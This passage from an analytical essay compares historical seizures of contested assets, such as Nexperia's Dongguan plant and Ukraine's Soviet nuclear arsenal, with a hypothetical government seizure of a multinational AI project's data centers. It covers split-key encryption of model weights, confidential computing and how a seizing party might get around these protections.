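Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, is a more complicated case because each side took one part of a single production line. It makes simple chips that control car parts such as headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). It makes wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, mainly in Hamburg and Manchester, and other plants cut them up and package the individual chips. About 70% of its shipments came from its packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according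 to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions. He feared that its Shanghai-listed owner, Wingtech, would move technology and production to China. Nexperia's European managers also went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes. In October the court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and gave an independent administrator the votes on Wingtech's shares. Wingtech kept title to the shares but could no longer use them to run Nexperia.

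China responded within days by banning exports from the Dongguan plant, which left European carmakers short of chips. Nexperia's Chinese unit told its employees to follow local managers and ignore orders from the head office. At the end of October the head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the unit had not paid for them as agreed. The Dutch authorities had legal control over a company that could no longer direct its largest packaging plant, and the plant's Chinese managers were running out of chips to package.

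Beijing began to allow some exports in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. The company remained divided because the court's measures were still in force. On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been properly managed, as Nexperia (2026) announced. It ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Sterling and Meijer reported that the judges wanted "decisive management" that the dispute would not hinder. But the ruling gave the European managers no practical way to command the staff in Dongguan.

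Both sides looked for substitutes. The Chinese unit began looking for other wafers in late 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it had rebuilt a domestic supply chain after 330 days, with its logic chips and MOSFETs, a common kind of electronic switch, manufactured in China (DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026)). China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) calls the announcement a remarkable turnaround. Neither account establishes how many chips the plant now ships, and carmakers usually test a replacement chip for many months before accepting it. The European side still has packaging plants in Malaysia and the Philippines, and in September it agreed to make and package chips in India with Tata Electronics.

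The split has been expensive. Wingtech lost 406 million yuan (about $60 million) in the first half of 2026, and its revenue fell by 94%, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). The drop in revenue overstates the damage to Dongguan, because Wingtech had also sold most of its electronics-assembly business and lost control of Nexperia's overseas sales.

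Both sides have also gone to court. At Wingtech's request, a Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan ($300 million) of Nexperia's assets in China (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*, 2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In October, Nexperia's head office still could not get financial information from its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

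Each side's legal rights had little effect at the factories it did not hold. The wafer cutoff shows that withholding an essential input can work, at least for several months, even against a plant with its government's full support. The cutoff also gave the Chinese unit a strong reason to stop depending on European wafers. In *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*, Li describes the possible result as two increasingly separate businesses.

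### What decides whether a seized asset runs

Most industrial assets need several inputs at once, and the scarcest one limits output. Let *s*, *p* and *m* stand for the available staff, parts and materials, and market, each as a share of what full production requires. The asset can then produce at most

min(*s*, *p*, *m*)

of its full output. On Rieber's estimate, the limit from staff and parts at Abadan was about 0.3, while the limit from the market was about 0.05. Training more engineers would not have increased production. At Suez *m* stayed close to 1, so Egypt had to solve only the shortage of pilots.

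A seizing party can replace a skill more easily when many others have it. Ship pilots worked in ports all over the world, but only American companies and the US Navy knew the F-14 well. The seizing party also needs someone willing to sell it what it lacks. Rivals of the excluded parties have a motive to help but may not have what it needs. The Soviet Union sent pilots to Egypt but had too few tankers to move much Iranian oil.

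A party that can use a seized asset itself doesn't need to find buyers. Russia could fill the airliners it kept with domestic passengers, and Iran could use its F-14s against Iraq. But the Abadan refinery was far too large for Iran's own needs, so Iran needed foreign buyers. Such buyers have the most power over the holder when they can easily buy elsewhere.

Finally, the seizing party has to replace the scarcest input before it runs out of money, stocks or political support. Egypt did this in days, while Nexperia's Chinese unit took most of a year. Iran still had no substitute for the tankers at the time of the coup, more than two years after nationalization.

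| Asset | What its holder lacked | Substitute | Need for outside buyers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadan refinery | Tankers, buyers, some experts | Promoted Iranian staff, but few tankers | Very high | Small output for Iran's own use |
| Suez Canal | Pilots | Remaining pilots and foreign recruits | High, but ships had no good alternative | Near-normal traffic within days |
| Iran's F-14s | Parts and missiles | Stripped aircraft, smuggling, Iranian factories | None | A reduced fleet for decades |
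| Dongguan plant | Wafers | Chinese manufacturers | High, with many buyers in China | Months of disruption, then partial recovery |

### Staff and electricity at a seized data center

A large data center can run with a few hundred permanent staff or fewer. Many of them are electricians, cooling technicians and network engineers, whose skills are common at ordinary data centers. A state with a sizable computing industry could replace them much as Egypt replaced its pilots, by hiring abroad and tolerating more breakdowns. Liquid cooling for AI racks is a newer specialty, so mistakes with it would be more likely at first.

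The engineers who keep a training run working across thousands of processors are harder to find. They often work in another city or country, so troops who seize the building often won't capture them. Their refusal to help would hinder training a new model much more than running one the seizing party could already load. A seizing party that still has access to a capable AI system can now use it to do part of this software work.

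If staff refused to work, they would probably delay operation by days or weeks if replacements were available, and by months if not. Even a short delay could help MacAskill's smaller founders if they used it to cut off the site's other inputs. Waiting for the new operators to fail would be a poor plan, given what happened at Suez. A boycott like the one against Iranian oil would not stop a seizing party that wants the AI for its own use. Chip failures would limit the seizing party over a longer period.

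The supply of electricity depends much more on who the seizing party is. A host government usually controls the grid and can order the utility to keep supplying the site. Foreign governments could interfere only if the country imported its power or the fuel for its power plants. A company or faction that held the data center against its government would be far more vulnerable, because the utility could cut the power without sending anyone inside.

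Backup generators would not solve this problem for long. A data center that draws one gigawatt uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. Diesel generators burn roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so they would need about 6 million liters of fuel a day, or some 200 large tanker trucks. The government could stop those trucks. A faction could make its fuel last longer by running only a small part of the site, which might be enough to use an existing model but not to train a new one at full scale.

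## Coded locks on nuclear weapons in other hands

Iran lacked tankers and the Dongguan plant lacked wafers because of how their industries had developed. An owner can also create such a shortage on purpose, by building equipment that won't work without a code and keeping the code somewhere else. The United States began doing this in the 1960s with nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries. The lock, called a permissive action link, prevents the warhead from arming until someone enters the correct code, according to War on the Rocks.

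### American bombs on allied aircraft

American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons in peacetime, including those meant for allied forces. This was easy while the bombs were in American storehouses. But NATO wanted to be ready to respond to a surprise attack within minutes, so it kept some bombs on allied aircraft and some warheads on missiles at their launch sites. Officials admitted that this made custody harder to maintain, according to a National Security Archive briefing reposted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020). Weapons such as the Genie air-to-air rocket would leave American custody as soon as the allied pilot took off.

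The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, held a closed session on the problem on 2 February 1960. Ramey recalls in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that a well-informed story appeared in a New York newspaper the next morning and that President Eisenhower discussed the subject later that day. Committee members toured NATO bases late that year. At one base they found allied fighter-bombers loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single young American with a rifle. The committee came to doubt whether the United States still legally possessed such weapons.

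The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the existing arrangements were adequate and worried that a lock might keep a weapon from working when they needed it. An official named Pender wrote that a lock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon, but that it "would probably remove the primary motive for seizure" (OpEdNews).

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces were to use them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes the advice he received from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. Wiesner listed four possible aims for a lock, each harder to achieve than the last:

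1. stopping a deranged individual
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. preventing American or allied troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis or a battle
4. making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it by force

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably be decisive against the deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. They could not fully achieve the fourth aim, which he wrote would require developing a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. He recommended research on such a weapon, but advised that the simpler locks were cheap and could be in place by August 1964. In March 1963 the government gave the program the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963).

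Wiesner also pointed out that the code could be kept at any level of command. In an emergency, headquarters could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon, and the bomb would then be as ready to use as one without a lock. The old risk would also return, because anyone who captured the officer might get the code.

### What a delay is worth

A lock that a skilled party can eventually defeat still gives others time to recover the weapon or disable it. Let *L* be the time the seizing party needs to get past the lock, and *R* the time others need to respond. The lock prevents use if

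*R* < *L*

A lock that holds for two weeks is enough if friendly troops can retake the base in two days, but it only delays the weapon's use if nobody is willing to send troops. In West Germany in the 1960s, the United States had a large army close to most of its bombs, so even a modest lock could be enough. Negotiators can also use the time if they have something to offer or threaten.

### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

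When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022) lists 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 shorter-range "tactical" weapons. The number of cruise missiles is uncertain, and *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn 2017) gives 1,068. Excluding tactical weapons, the total was therefore roughly 1,800 to 2,300 warheads.

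Agreements signed that December required the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to decide jointly, over a special telephone link, whether to use these weapons. But Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and the commander of the joint forces, Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, held the authority to launch. The command cables ran directly to Moscow. Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him order a strike in an emergency without consulting the other leaders.

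Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a "blocking button" that could stop a launch from Ukrainian soil. The head of a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems told him in April 1992 that nobody could add one without Russia's agreement. Kravchuk settled for a procedure in which he would exchange codes with General Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. This worked only if Mikhtyuk chose to consult him after receiving a launch order from Moscow. Mearsheimer (1993) wrote in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that Ukraine had the authority to veto a launch but not the capability.

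Kravchuk had more success in taking over the troops. In April 1992 he claimed "administrative control" of the nuclear forces, which covered everything except the command system, and units began swearing an oath to Ukraine. The bomber crews had sworn it by mid-1992 and the guards at the four central warhead stores by mid-1993, but the top missile commanders kept their Soviet oath until early 1994.

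An earlier essay by Budjeryn, reprinted by Euromaidan Press as *Was Ukraine's nuclear disarmament a blunder?*, says instead that the Russian military had custody of the warheads throughout. Her later account is probably more reliable, because it draws on interviews with Ukraine's first defense minister and a missile division commander. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, which she wrote with Matthew Bunn, also reports that units with physical custody of warheads took Ukrainian oaths in mid-1993. If so, Ukraine had troops who could keep Russia from the warheads by force, but it still could not launch them.

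Moscow had already removed the tactical weapons by then. Kravchuk halted the transfers in February 1992, complaining that nobody could confirm Russia was destroying the warheads, and let them resume in April after Yeltsin agreed to inspections. The last train left on the night of 5 May, according to General Mykola Filatov, who commanded a missile division at the time. He argues in The Ukrainian Week's *Ukraine's leadership should have fought to keep its tactical nuclear weapons* that these were the ones worth keeping because they could be stored for years with little upkeep. Russia recovered them within five months of the Soviet collapse, before Ukraine had set up its own system for guarding and controlling them.

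### Estimates of the time and cost of taking control

Estimates differed on how long Ukraine would need before it could use the remaining weapons without Moscow. Russian officers told Time that the Ukrainians could break the launch codes in six months to a year, while Western analysts thought full operational control would take 12 to 18 months. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, believed that the bombers and their cruise missiles had the weakest protection, and wrote that the coded locks on the missiles were "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

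| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Russian officers, in Time | Breaking the launch codes | 6–12 months |
| Western analysts, in Euromaidan Press | Full operational control | 12–18 months |
| Blair, in Sinovets and Budjeryn | Assembling a first deterrent from what Ukraine already had | "Relatively small" initial cost |
| Ukrainian government, in Euromaidan Press | A nuclear weapons program | At least $2 billion |
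| Ukraine's space agency, in Sinovets and Budjeryn | New missile controls, a uranium enrichment plant and a warhead factory | $3 billion |
| Ukraine's foreign ministry, in Sinovets and Budjeryn | Reprocessing material from expired warheads | $400–500 million a year |

The longest time estimate is three times the shortest. The cost estimates disagree less than they appear to, because Blair priced a force that would work for a few years and the Ukrainian agencies priced one that would last. The foreign ministry expected the warheads to reach the end of their service life within five to ten years. Ukraine could build missiles but not new warheads, and of the four successor states only Russia had the complete nuclear weapons industry, as Budjeryn explains in Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*.

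Nobody can check these estimates against a real attempt. Russian and American intelligence reportedly noticed Ukrainian interference with the command system in 1993, but Sinovets and Budjeryn could not corroborate the reports, and Russia had an interest in spreading alarm. General Anatoliy Lopata, then chief of Ukraine's general staff, said his staff never received an order to plan for taking operational control.

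### Fuel, money and assurances

Ukraine's leaders mostly treated the weapons as something to bargain with. Kravchuk's government argued that Ukraine owned them as an equal heir of the Soviet Union and deserved payment for giving them up. It could also prevent the United States and Russia from carrying out START, their 1991 treaty on reducing long-range weapons, by keeping inspectors and removal teams away from the missiles. In November 1993 the Ukrainian parliament approved the treaty but rejected the clause committing Ukraine to become a non-nuclear state.

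Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed a deal on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia, and Russia would compensate it for their uranium with fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power plants. The United States was already buying 500 tons of uranium from dismantled Soviet warheads for about $17 billion, and it paid Russia part of this early so that the fuel deliveries could start. A secret annex extended the compensation to the tactical weapons Ukraine had already handed over. Ukraine received more than $1 billion, partly through forgiveness of its energy debts to Russia.

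Ukraine also wanted a binding promise of protection, but the United States would not give one. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia pledged to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The document set out no consequences for breaking these pledges. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

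Ukraine therefore received fuel and a Russian promise in exchange for the warheads. Russia could not take back fuel that Ukrainian reactors had already burned, but it could break its promise once Ukraine no longer had the warheads to bargain with.

### Did the codes decide the outcome?

Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Could Ukraine Have Retained Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (2022) says that Ukraine "never had the ability to launch those missiles" because Moscow controlled the safeguards. On this reading, custody was worth little, and Ukraine gave up weapons it could not have used. This is accurate for 1991, but it assumes that Moscow's control would have lasted. The same article acknowledges that the Ukrainians might have found a way around the safeguards.

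Budjeryn argues instead, in an essay in Euromaidan Press, that Ukraine could have taken control of the weapons and had to decide whether it should. On this reading the codes would only have delayed Ukraine, and the real obstacles were cost, maintenance and diplomatic pressure. Ukraine had hyperinflation and needed loans from the International Monetary Fund. Western governments warned that a nuclear Ukraine would face isolation and sanctions, and Russia might have attacked. Kravchuk also feared the missiles, many of which held toxic, corrosive fuel and depended on Russian servicing. He said they could become "more dangerous than Chernobyl".

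Sinovets and Budjeryn agree that Ukraine could have taken control of the weapons, but they doubt that cost and isolation alone explain why it didn't try. Ukraine had more of the necessary industry and expertise than India, Pakistan or North Korea, which all built nuclear weapons despite economic hardship and foreign disapproval. One Ukrainian company had made devices that blocked unauthorized access to Soviet missiles. They think Ukraine didn't try because its leaders, with few exceptions, did not see the weapons as a way to deter an attack.

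The dates are evidence against the first reading. If Ukraine had started work in January 1992, it would have had control by July 1993 even by the slowest published estimate, six months before the deal. So the locks alone cannot explain why Ukraine never controlled the weapons.

The locks still made the outside pressure more effective. An attempt to take control would have lasted months and involved many engineers, so other governments would probably have noticed in time to cut off aid or threaten force. Ukraine would have been much harder to pressure if it could have fired the missiles on its first day of independence. But custody alone had some value, since Russia and the United States paid more than $1 billion to end it.

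Kazakhstan is a partial comparison with Ukraine. It inherited 104 missiles with 1,040 warheads but had no missile industry, and most of its nuclear officers were Slavs whose loyalty it could not count on. President Nursultan Nazarbayev called his country a "temporary" nuclear state for a few months, then agreed to give up the weapons in May 1992 while seeking American investment. Ukraine held out longer and won compensation that Kazakhstan and Belarus later shared. Ukraine's ability to defeat the locks may have increased that compensation, even though it never used that ability.

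### Incirlik, July 2016

The attempted coup in Turkey on 15 July 2016 was a shorter test. According to unofficial reports cited in Woolf's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (2016), the United States was storing about 50 nuclear bombs at Incirlik, a Turkish air base it shared. The Guardian's *Turkey coup attempt raises fears over safety of US nuclear stockpile* (2016) puts them in 21 vaults. The base was also an operational center of the coup, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up* (2016).

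The Turkish government closed the base for several hours and cut off its electricity. It arrested the Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, and 11 others. The base ran on backup generators for almost a week, according to WGBH's *Power finally restored at Turkey's key air base for US operations* (2017).

Nobody is known to have tried to take the bombs, so the episode is little evidence of how strong the locks were. According to War on the Rocks, anyone who tried would first have had to fight American guards and open a vault. The lock was the last barrier and would have mattered most if the guards had lost.

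But the episode shows how quickly an allied base can become unsafe. One of the plotters commanded the Turkish side of the base, and the government that defeated them then cut off power to the American forces as well. The bombs were still there some years later, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Urgent* called for their removal. The United States could have flown them out but had kept relying on its guards, vaults and locks.

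### Locking a machine that never stops

A nuclear weapon is unusually well suited to a coded lock because its owner hopes never to use it. It can stay locked for decades without losing deterrent value, so anyone who seizes it on a random day will almost certainly find it locked.

A data center is useful only while it is running. If it runs 95% of the time, there is a 95% chance that it will be unlocked when a surprise seizure happens. The lock would then help only if the machines soon needed new permission to keep running, or if someone outside could switch off the chips. Splitting the keys to the model weights among several countries would not by itself stop a model that was already running.

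Continuous use also tempts the operator to weaken the lock. The Joint Chiefs worried about a code arriving late in a war that might never happen, but a data center operator could lose customers any time a key was delayed. An easy way to avoid delays is to keep a working key on site. This is like giving the code to the officer beside the bomb, and whoever seized the building would probably get the key too.

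If the United States seized the project's data centers, MacAskill's smaller founders would also have less leverage than the governments that wanted the weapons removed from Ukraine. Those governments could offer money or withhold aid, and Russia had an army nearby. The founders could not retake a site in Texas, and the United States would depend on them far less than Ukraine depended on the West. A lock that held for a year would give them a year to bargain from a weak position. To do better, they would need something closer to Wiesner's fourth aim, a system that permanently disabled itself when someone tried to force it.

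## Encrypted weights and split keys

MacAskill's plan would split the weights only "if technically feasible", according to Forethought's outline. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them, so a government that seized a stored copy could not read it. But a model cannot run while its weights are encrypted, so the founders would have to keep them decrypted for as long as the model ran.

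### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data with a key, a long random number, so that only someone with the right key can recover the original. Encryption at rest protects a file on a disk, and encryption in transit protects it while it crosses a network. Both are routine. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, points out that neither stops the company that runs a machine from reading the machine's memory while it works. Protecting data while the machine processes it is called encryption in use, and it is much harder.

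A chip has to decrypt each of a language model's weights before using it, because the model produces each word by multiplying numbers that represent the text so far by its weights, layer after layer. Suppose one weight is 3 and the number arriving from the text is 4, so the chip has to produce 12. If its memory holds an encrypted version of the 3, say 8,146, ordinary multiplication gives 32,584, and decrypting that number does not give 12. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, states that running a model "requires full access" to its weights, inputs and outputs.

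### Splitting a key

The founders can encrypt the weights and split the key instead of splitting the weights. A 256-bit key can encrypt a file of several terabytes, and they can store copies of the encrypted file wherever they like.

If the key were cut into nine pieces, losing one would make the weights permanently unreadable, and anyone who collected eight could guess the ninth. The missing piece would be about 28 bits long, so a laptop could try all of the roughly 270 million possibilities in minutes.

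The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979, called threshold secret sharing. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. To require *k* holders, the dealer makes the secret *s* the constant term of a polynomial and chooses the other coefficients at random:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

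The first holder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. All arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

In a toy example modulo 11, the secret is 5 and any two of three holders can recover it. The dealer picks a random slope, 3, so *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*.

- Holder 1 receives 5 + 3 = 8.
- Holder 2 receives 5 + 6 = 11, which leaves 0.
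- Holder 3 receives 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves 3.

If holders 1 and 2 combine their shares, they can calculate the slope as 0 − 8 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. Holders 2 and 3 get a slope of 3 − 0 = 3, and going back two steps from *x* = 2 gives 0 − 6 = −6, which is also 5 modulo 11. The values of holders 1 and 3 differ by 3 − 8 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret 5.

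Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. It could be 0 if the slope were 8, 1 if the slope were 7, and so on through all 11 possibilities, which are equally likely because the dealer chose the slope at random. A faster computer would not help, because the share does not contain enough information to determine the secret.

### Six of nine founders

For MacAskill's plan, the dealer would use a polynomial of degree five and a prime larger than any possible key. Each of the nine founders would get one point. Any six could recover the key together, but any five would learn nothing about it from their points. The United States would need five of the other eight founders to open the weights, and any four founders could prevent this by refusing.

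This arrangement doesn't match the plan's voting rules, under which no major decision can pass without the United States. Decryption depends only on how many founders combine their key shares, so six of the smaller founders could decrypt the weights even if the United States objected.

The United States would probably object, but the project could address the objection by encrypting the weights twice. The United States would hold one key, and the other eight founders would split the second so that any five of them could reconstruct it. Opening the weights would still take six founders, and one of them would have to be the United States. But if the United States left the project, the others could no longer open the copies stored in their own countries.

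### From a stored file to a running model

A model's encrypted weights can be decrypted only if a minimum number of key holders, called a quorum, agree. The quorum has no control over the weights after they are decrypted.

1. Training finishes, leaving readable weights in the memory of thousands of chips. The project encrypts them, splits the key and deletes the readable copies.
2. The founders decide to put the model to work. Six of them send their shares to a server at the data center, which reconstructs the key.
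3. The data center decrypts the weights and loads them into its chips.
4. The server deletes the key, but the weights stay readable in the chips while the model runs.
5. The United States seizes the site and leaves the power on.

If the seizure comes before step 2, the other founders can deny the seizing party use of the model. After step 3, the seizing party has a working model, needs nobody else's share, and can make a permanent copy on ordinary hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls copying weights trivial for someone with unthrottled access. At 10 gigabits a second, a speed common in data centers, a two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that the size of such files makes them hard to smuggle out unnoticed, but a government that has occupied the building doesn't need to hide the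 copying.

If the seizing party can't copy the decrypted weights, it will gradually lose access to the model. The weights are erased from the chips when the power goes off, so a machine that crashes needs the key again. If the site is running 1,000 copies of the model and each crashes at random, on average once in 30 days, only about 50 would still be running after 90 days.

By the same figures, a site with 1,000 copies would need the key about 33 times a day, so the operator would want to keep it nearby. Ministers in nine capitals would not confer that often. Since whoever seized the building would also get a key stored there, each founder could instead run a server that releases its share automatically when an approved machine requests it. Four founders could then stop all further loading by switching off their servers, but they would have to notice the seizure and act. For especially risky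 models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when someone needs to decrypt the weights, which would suit a model that rarely restarts.

### Ways around the quorum

The seizing party could pressure the key holders. The United States would need shares from five of the eight founding governments, most of which rely on it for defense. Refusal works only if at least four founders hold out, and each may fear that the others will give in first. Four founders could escape the pressure by destroying their shares, because the key could then no longer be recovered. But every other founder would also lose the stored weights, and a model already running would be unaffected.

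The seizing party may be able to reach some of the shares from the start. The most convenient place for a key is a service run by the same cloud company that hosts the model. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who takes over the owner's account there can change the access rules and decrypt the weights. The United States could order an American company to do the same. If three of its allies kept their shares with American cloud companies, the United States would have four shares, including its own, and need only two more. Renting a server in Frankfurt from an American company might not help, because the company would still have to obey the American government.

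A seizing party that found an old, readable copy of the weights would not need the key shares. Training software saves the weights at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of work, and engineers copy these versions for testing. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the recognized weak points. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying the readable weights once the encrypted version is ready, or keeping them inside protected hardware throughout training. Inspectors can confirm that a particular disk is empty, but not that no other copy exists. A slightly older version might be nearly as useful as the final one, and a seizing party with enough chips could train it further.

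### Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI

The encryption itself could also fail. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that help secure the internet. The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and, according to both companies, posed no immediate threat to the public. The flaws did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name any algorithm in the statement. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government have disclosed whether the findings break a standard or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

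Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the National Security Agency told operators to inventory their public-key algorithms. This suggests that a split-key scheme is most exposed where it uses public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate secretly, or check each other's signatures, without having agreed on a key beforehand. The founders would use it to send their shares to the data center. If they used an algorithm vulnerable to quantum computers, someone who had recorded the traffic might later extract the shares.

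The split has no such weakness. Five shares are compatible with every possible key, so no mathematical discovery could recover the right one from them. The file is encrypted with a different kind of algorithm, usually AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, with fewer rounds than the full version. The attack did not affect any system in use. More recent work by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, but also did not produce a practical break. Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in those two standards over the long run.

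None of this suggests that a seizing party could open properly encrypted weights today. The founders should still plan for the possibility that it could do so later, because they can't take back an encrypted file once someone has copied it, and they can re-encrypt only their own copies. A government that had seized the world's leading AI project could also use its models to try to break the encryption.

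### Shielding the weights from the machine's owner

Confidential computing is the industry's attempt to protect data while it is being processed. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. The processor encrypts what this environment writes to memory, using keys that no outside software can read, and disables the tools engineers normally use to inspect a running program. The operating system can usually read everything on a machine, but it can read this environment's memory only in encrypted form.

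A key holder in London still has to check that a machine in Texas is sealed before sending it anything. This check is called remote attestation, and it works as follows in the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

1. The program inside the sealed environment creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program's code. It puts the fingerprint and the public key in a report and signs the report with a key of its own.
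3. The service holding the weights' key checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program its owner approved.
4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only the sealed environment can open it.

Each founder could run this check separately and release its share only to a program that all nine had inspected. The complete key would then never exist outside the sealed hardware. The founders would also have to decide whose requests the program may accept. If it accepts requests from anyone, a seizing party can use the model without seeing the weights. A program that accepts only requests signed by approved users would be harder to exploit, though many of those users might work for the seizing government.

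Chips that can do this for large models are already on the market. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that Hopper and Blackwell processors both encrypt the data passing between them and the rest of the machine. The largest models don't fit on one processor, so the traffic between processors needs protection too. When eight Hopper processors work together, that traffic is unencrypted, but Blackwell encrypts it. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack at close to normal speed.

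Nvidia guarantees protection against basic physical attacks, such as eavesdropping on the connections between components, but excludes sophisticated ones. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that AMD and Intel make a similar exclusion. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated protections of this kind.

Nvidia also excludes denial of service, such as an operator cutting the power. This would help MacAskill's smaller founders. The processor destroys its temporary keys when it resets, so a party that seized the machines and switched them off would lose the model.

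ANSSI also notes that the guarantee assumes an honest manufacturer and does not cover anyone powerful enough to coerce it, which is a more serious exclusion for the founders. Attestation depends on the manufacturer's signature, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American companies. If the US government forced one of them to vouch for a machine that was not really sealed, the founders' servers would release their key shares to that machine. A Gulf state that seized the same hardware could not force the manufacturer to do this.

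### An employee and a government in the same building

Defenders of well-designed systems argue that standing next to a server may give a person no more access to its contents than being on another continent would. The technicians who replace parts usually have no password for the customer's programs. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its own operators cannot reach customers' data, and a third party has verified this, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a stricter design that divides the system into separate parts, uses one-way data links, and has mathematically verified rules for communication between the parts. It concludes that operators could build such sites now with proven technology.

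This is a good argument about a rogue employee, who has a few hours, limited equipment and colleagues who may notice. Procedures make his task even harder. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks, AI Frontiers reports. But ANSSI does not consider confidential computing sufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack. It advises customers who fear their provider to choose another one or to use their own hardware in a building they control. The founders couldn't follow this advice for the half of the project's computing power in the United States.

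A government that seizes the building also takes over its procedures. The guards now keep the owner's engineers out, and when a risky task requires a second person's approval, another official can give it. The government can send machines to its laboratories and ruin dozens of them while it learns. It also has experts, and the most capable cyber-espionage organizations have more than 1,000 staff and can sustain an operation for years, according to AI Frontiers. IAPS judges that AI data centers are not on track to withstand attackers this capable, even when the attackers start from outside.

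Comparing *L*, the time a lock holds, with *R*, the time others need to respond, explains much of the disagreement. Against an employee, *R* may be an hour, and a sealed processor could easily hold that long. Against a faction, *R* may be several days, and the hardware would have a fair chance of holding if the faction had no specialists. If the United States seized a site in Texas, the founders could not retake it, so the protection would have to last until the model was obsolete.

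| State of the weights when the seizure happens | Can the seizing party use the model? | Can it copy the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted on a disk, with the key split | Only with six shares | It can copy the encrypted file but not read it |
| Running on ordinary hardware | Yes | Yes, probably within hours |
| Running in sealed hardware that answers anyone | Yes, until the machines restart | Only by defeating the hardware |
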